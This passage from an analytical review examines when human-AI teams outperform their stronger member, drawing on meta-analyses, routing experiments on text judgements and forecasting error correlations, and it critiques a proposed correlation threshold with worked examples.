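On average, teams did better than their stronger member alone when that member was the person, and worse when it was the AI. One set of experiments in the collection shows both patterns, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

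Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the pattern could arise without it. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Suppose people reject 88% of wrong opposing advice and accept only 36% of right opposing advice, as they did with the aids that made opposite errors in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. In the running example, where the model is right 85% of the time and the person 80%, the team reaches 84%, one point below the model. If we swap the two accuracies and keep the overlap the same, the team reaches 86.6%, or 1.6 points above the person. People treat the advice the same way in both cases, but keeping their own answer does less harm when it is usually the better one.

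The average for image tasks was close to zero, so the overall loss is not a finding about images. The interval is wide enough to include a modest loss or gain. If newer vision models are more often the stronger member of the team, future image experiments may look more like the second row of the table than the fourth. The 2024 data cannot show this because they cover older systems and many tasks with text, numbers or video.

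They also provide little evidence about dividing the work, because only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In one of these, a model learned both to classify images and to predict how people would classify them, and it handed over the images that it predicted people would classify more accurately. The team was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone, so people added accuracy even though the model was better overall.

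A newer analysis by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) found no improvement in the average. It covered experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outliers reduced the gap with the better member to −0.20. Teams did better when people and AI had separate parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as a lead to follow up because those experiments may differ in other ways.

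AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Extraction errors could therefore affect the estimates. More importantly, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone, which is needed to tell whether people helped the AI. The other results can only show whether AI helped people.

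### Comparisons from text and forecasting

Two 2026 studies of text judgements show problems that can arise even when people and models fail on different items. Their tasks include checking facts and detecting deception, so their numbers do not transfer directly to images. In both studies, researchers collected people's and models' answers separately and tested routing, using a rule to choose whose answer to keep for each item.

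Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 items and took the most common answer among three people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a model with a much larger lead over people. The number of items that only the model got right and the required rate of correct picks can be calculated from the published figures.

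| | Shi and colleagues | Xu, Dahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 49.9% |
| Model's accuracy | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| Only people right | 12.7% of items | 8.9% of items |
| Only the model right | 15.5% of items | about 28% of items |
| Right picks needed to beat the model | more than 55% | more than about 76% |
| Change from routing | −0.3 points on average | +0.4 points at best |

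In the first study, pairing people with a model looked promising because their errors were less correlated (φ = 0.41) than those of two models (φ = 0.60), and always choosing the member that was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they selected the rule that performed best on the test items for each combination, the average result was slightly worse than using the better member alone.

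Confidence helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, one model had given the right answer higher confidence 73% of the time and the other 68%. For people, with confidence measured by how far the three agreed, the figure was 64%. Confidence alone is not enough for a router, which also has to find the model errors that people would correct. People were right on only 37% of the items that the first model got wrong, compared with 62.5% overall.

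People were less accurate on the items the model got wrong when they saw the AI's help. When they saw three candidate answers with reasons, they got only 21% of these items right. With another model and a method that split each question into smaller parts, the share fell from 36% to 22%. In both cases, people became more accurate on the items the model got right. The way the researchers assigned people to conditions does not establish cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if people adopted the model's errors. If they did, assistance could raise people's accuracy while leaving them with less to contribute to a team.

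In the second study, the accuracy gap between people and the model left people less room to add accuracy. If their errors had been independent, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of the items, but this happened on only 8.9%. The best rules kept the model's answer nearly every time and gained only about four correct answers out of 952. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain could easily be noise. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

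Correlated errors in forecasting are another reason for caution. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated when they predicted real events and social-science results. Asking a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

The paper also works out when a forecaster who does not know how good the AI is can be sure of benefiting from it. The yardstick is squared error, and the comparison is with the forecaster working alone, which is easier to beat than the better member. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, it is enough to know that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship with the outcomes. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

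largest possible error covariance < smallest possible covariance of AI forecast and outcome × share of variation in the person's forecasts that is error

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. If half of the variation in a person's forecasts is error, they can safely use an untested AI only if the error covariance is less than half of the AI's guaranteed covariance with the outcome. If only a tenth is error, the limit falls to a tenth, so accurate forecasters face the strictest limit. But if past cases show how the person's forecasts, the AI's forecasts and the outcomes are related, any new information in the AI's forecasts can help, even when the errors are positively correlated.

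### A proposed limit on the correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, go further and argue that complementarity becomes impossible once the error correlation φ reaches a certain threshold. Their argument covers any rule that uses the members' answers and confidence in a two-label task. If a is the better member's accuracy and b the other's, their formula simplifies to

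threshold ≈ (b − a + ab) / (1 − b)

They state that this form is exact only for accuracies near 50%, the level expected from guessing. For two members who are each right half the time, it gives a threshold of 0.5. From this they take the simpler rule that the threshold is about equal to the members' accuracy, and apply it to members who are right 75% or 80% of the time. At 80%, however, the formula gives 0.64 / 0.20 = 3.2, which would exclude nothing because no correlation can exceed 1. The threshold passes 1 at an accuracy of about 62%, so the formula is useless for most people and vision models worth pairing.

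The claim of impossibility also fails in a simple case. Suppose two members each get 200 of 1,000 two-label images wrong and share 180 of those errors. φ is then 0.875, above the supposed limit of 0.8. Both members are right on 780 images and they disagree on 40. Suppose the more confident member is right on 30 of those 40. A rule that follows the more confident member then gets 780 + 30 = 810 images right, so the team is 81% accurate, compared with 80% for each member alone.

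The problem is in the last step of the proof, which compares the best rule with always following the more accurate member. When the two members are equally accurate, following either one is correct on half of their disagreements, and using any informative difference in confidence does better. According to the proof, the best rule's success falls towards one half as the correlation approaches 1. For equally accurate members, this puts the threshold at 1, where they never disagree. The formula from Steyvers and colleagues for equally strong members likewise gives a gain at every latent correlation below 1. The proof also implies that the best rule does worse than the more accurate member above the threshold, which is impossible because a rule can follow that member every time.

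Conversely, if confidence doesn't help identify who is right when two equally accurate members disagree, a rule of this kind can't improve accuracy on a two-label task, even if their errors are independent. So no threshold on error correlation alone can distinguish which pairs can gain accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also tested their threshold on pairs of people and models classifying the noisy photographs from Steyvers and colleagues. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 points, while pairs above it gained an average of 0.3, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8. This fits the weaker conclusion that highly correlated errors leave little to gain. Some pairs above the threshold may still have gained, and the interval includes small average improvements.
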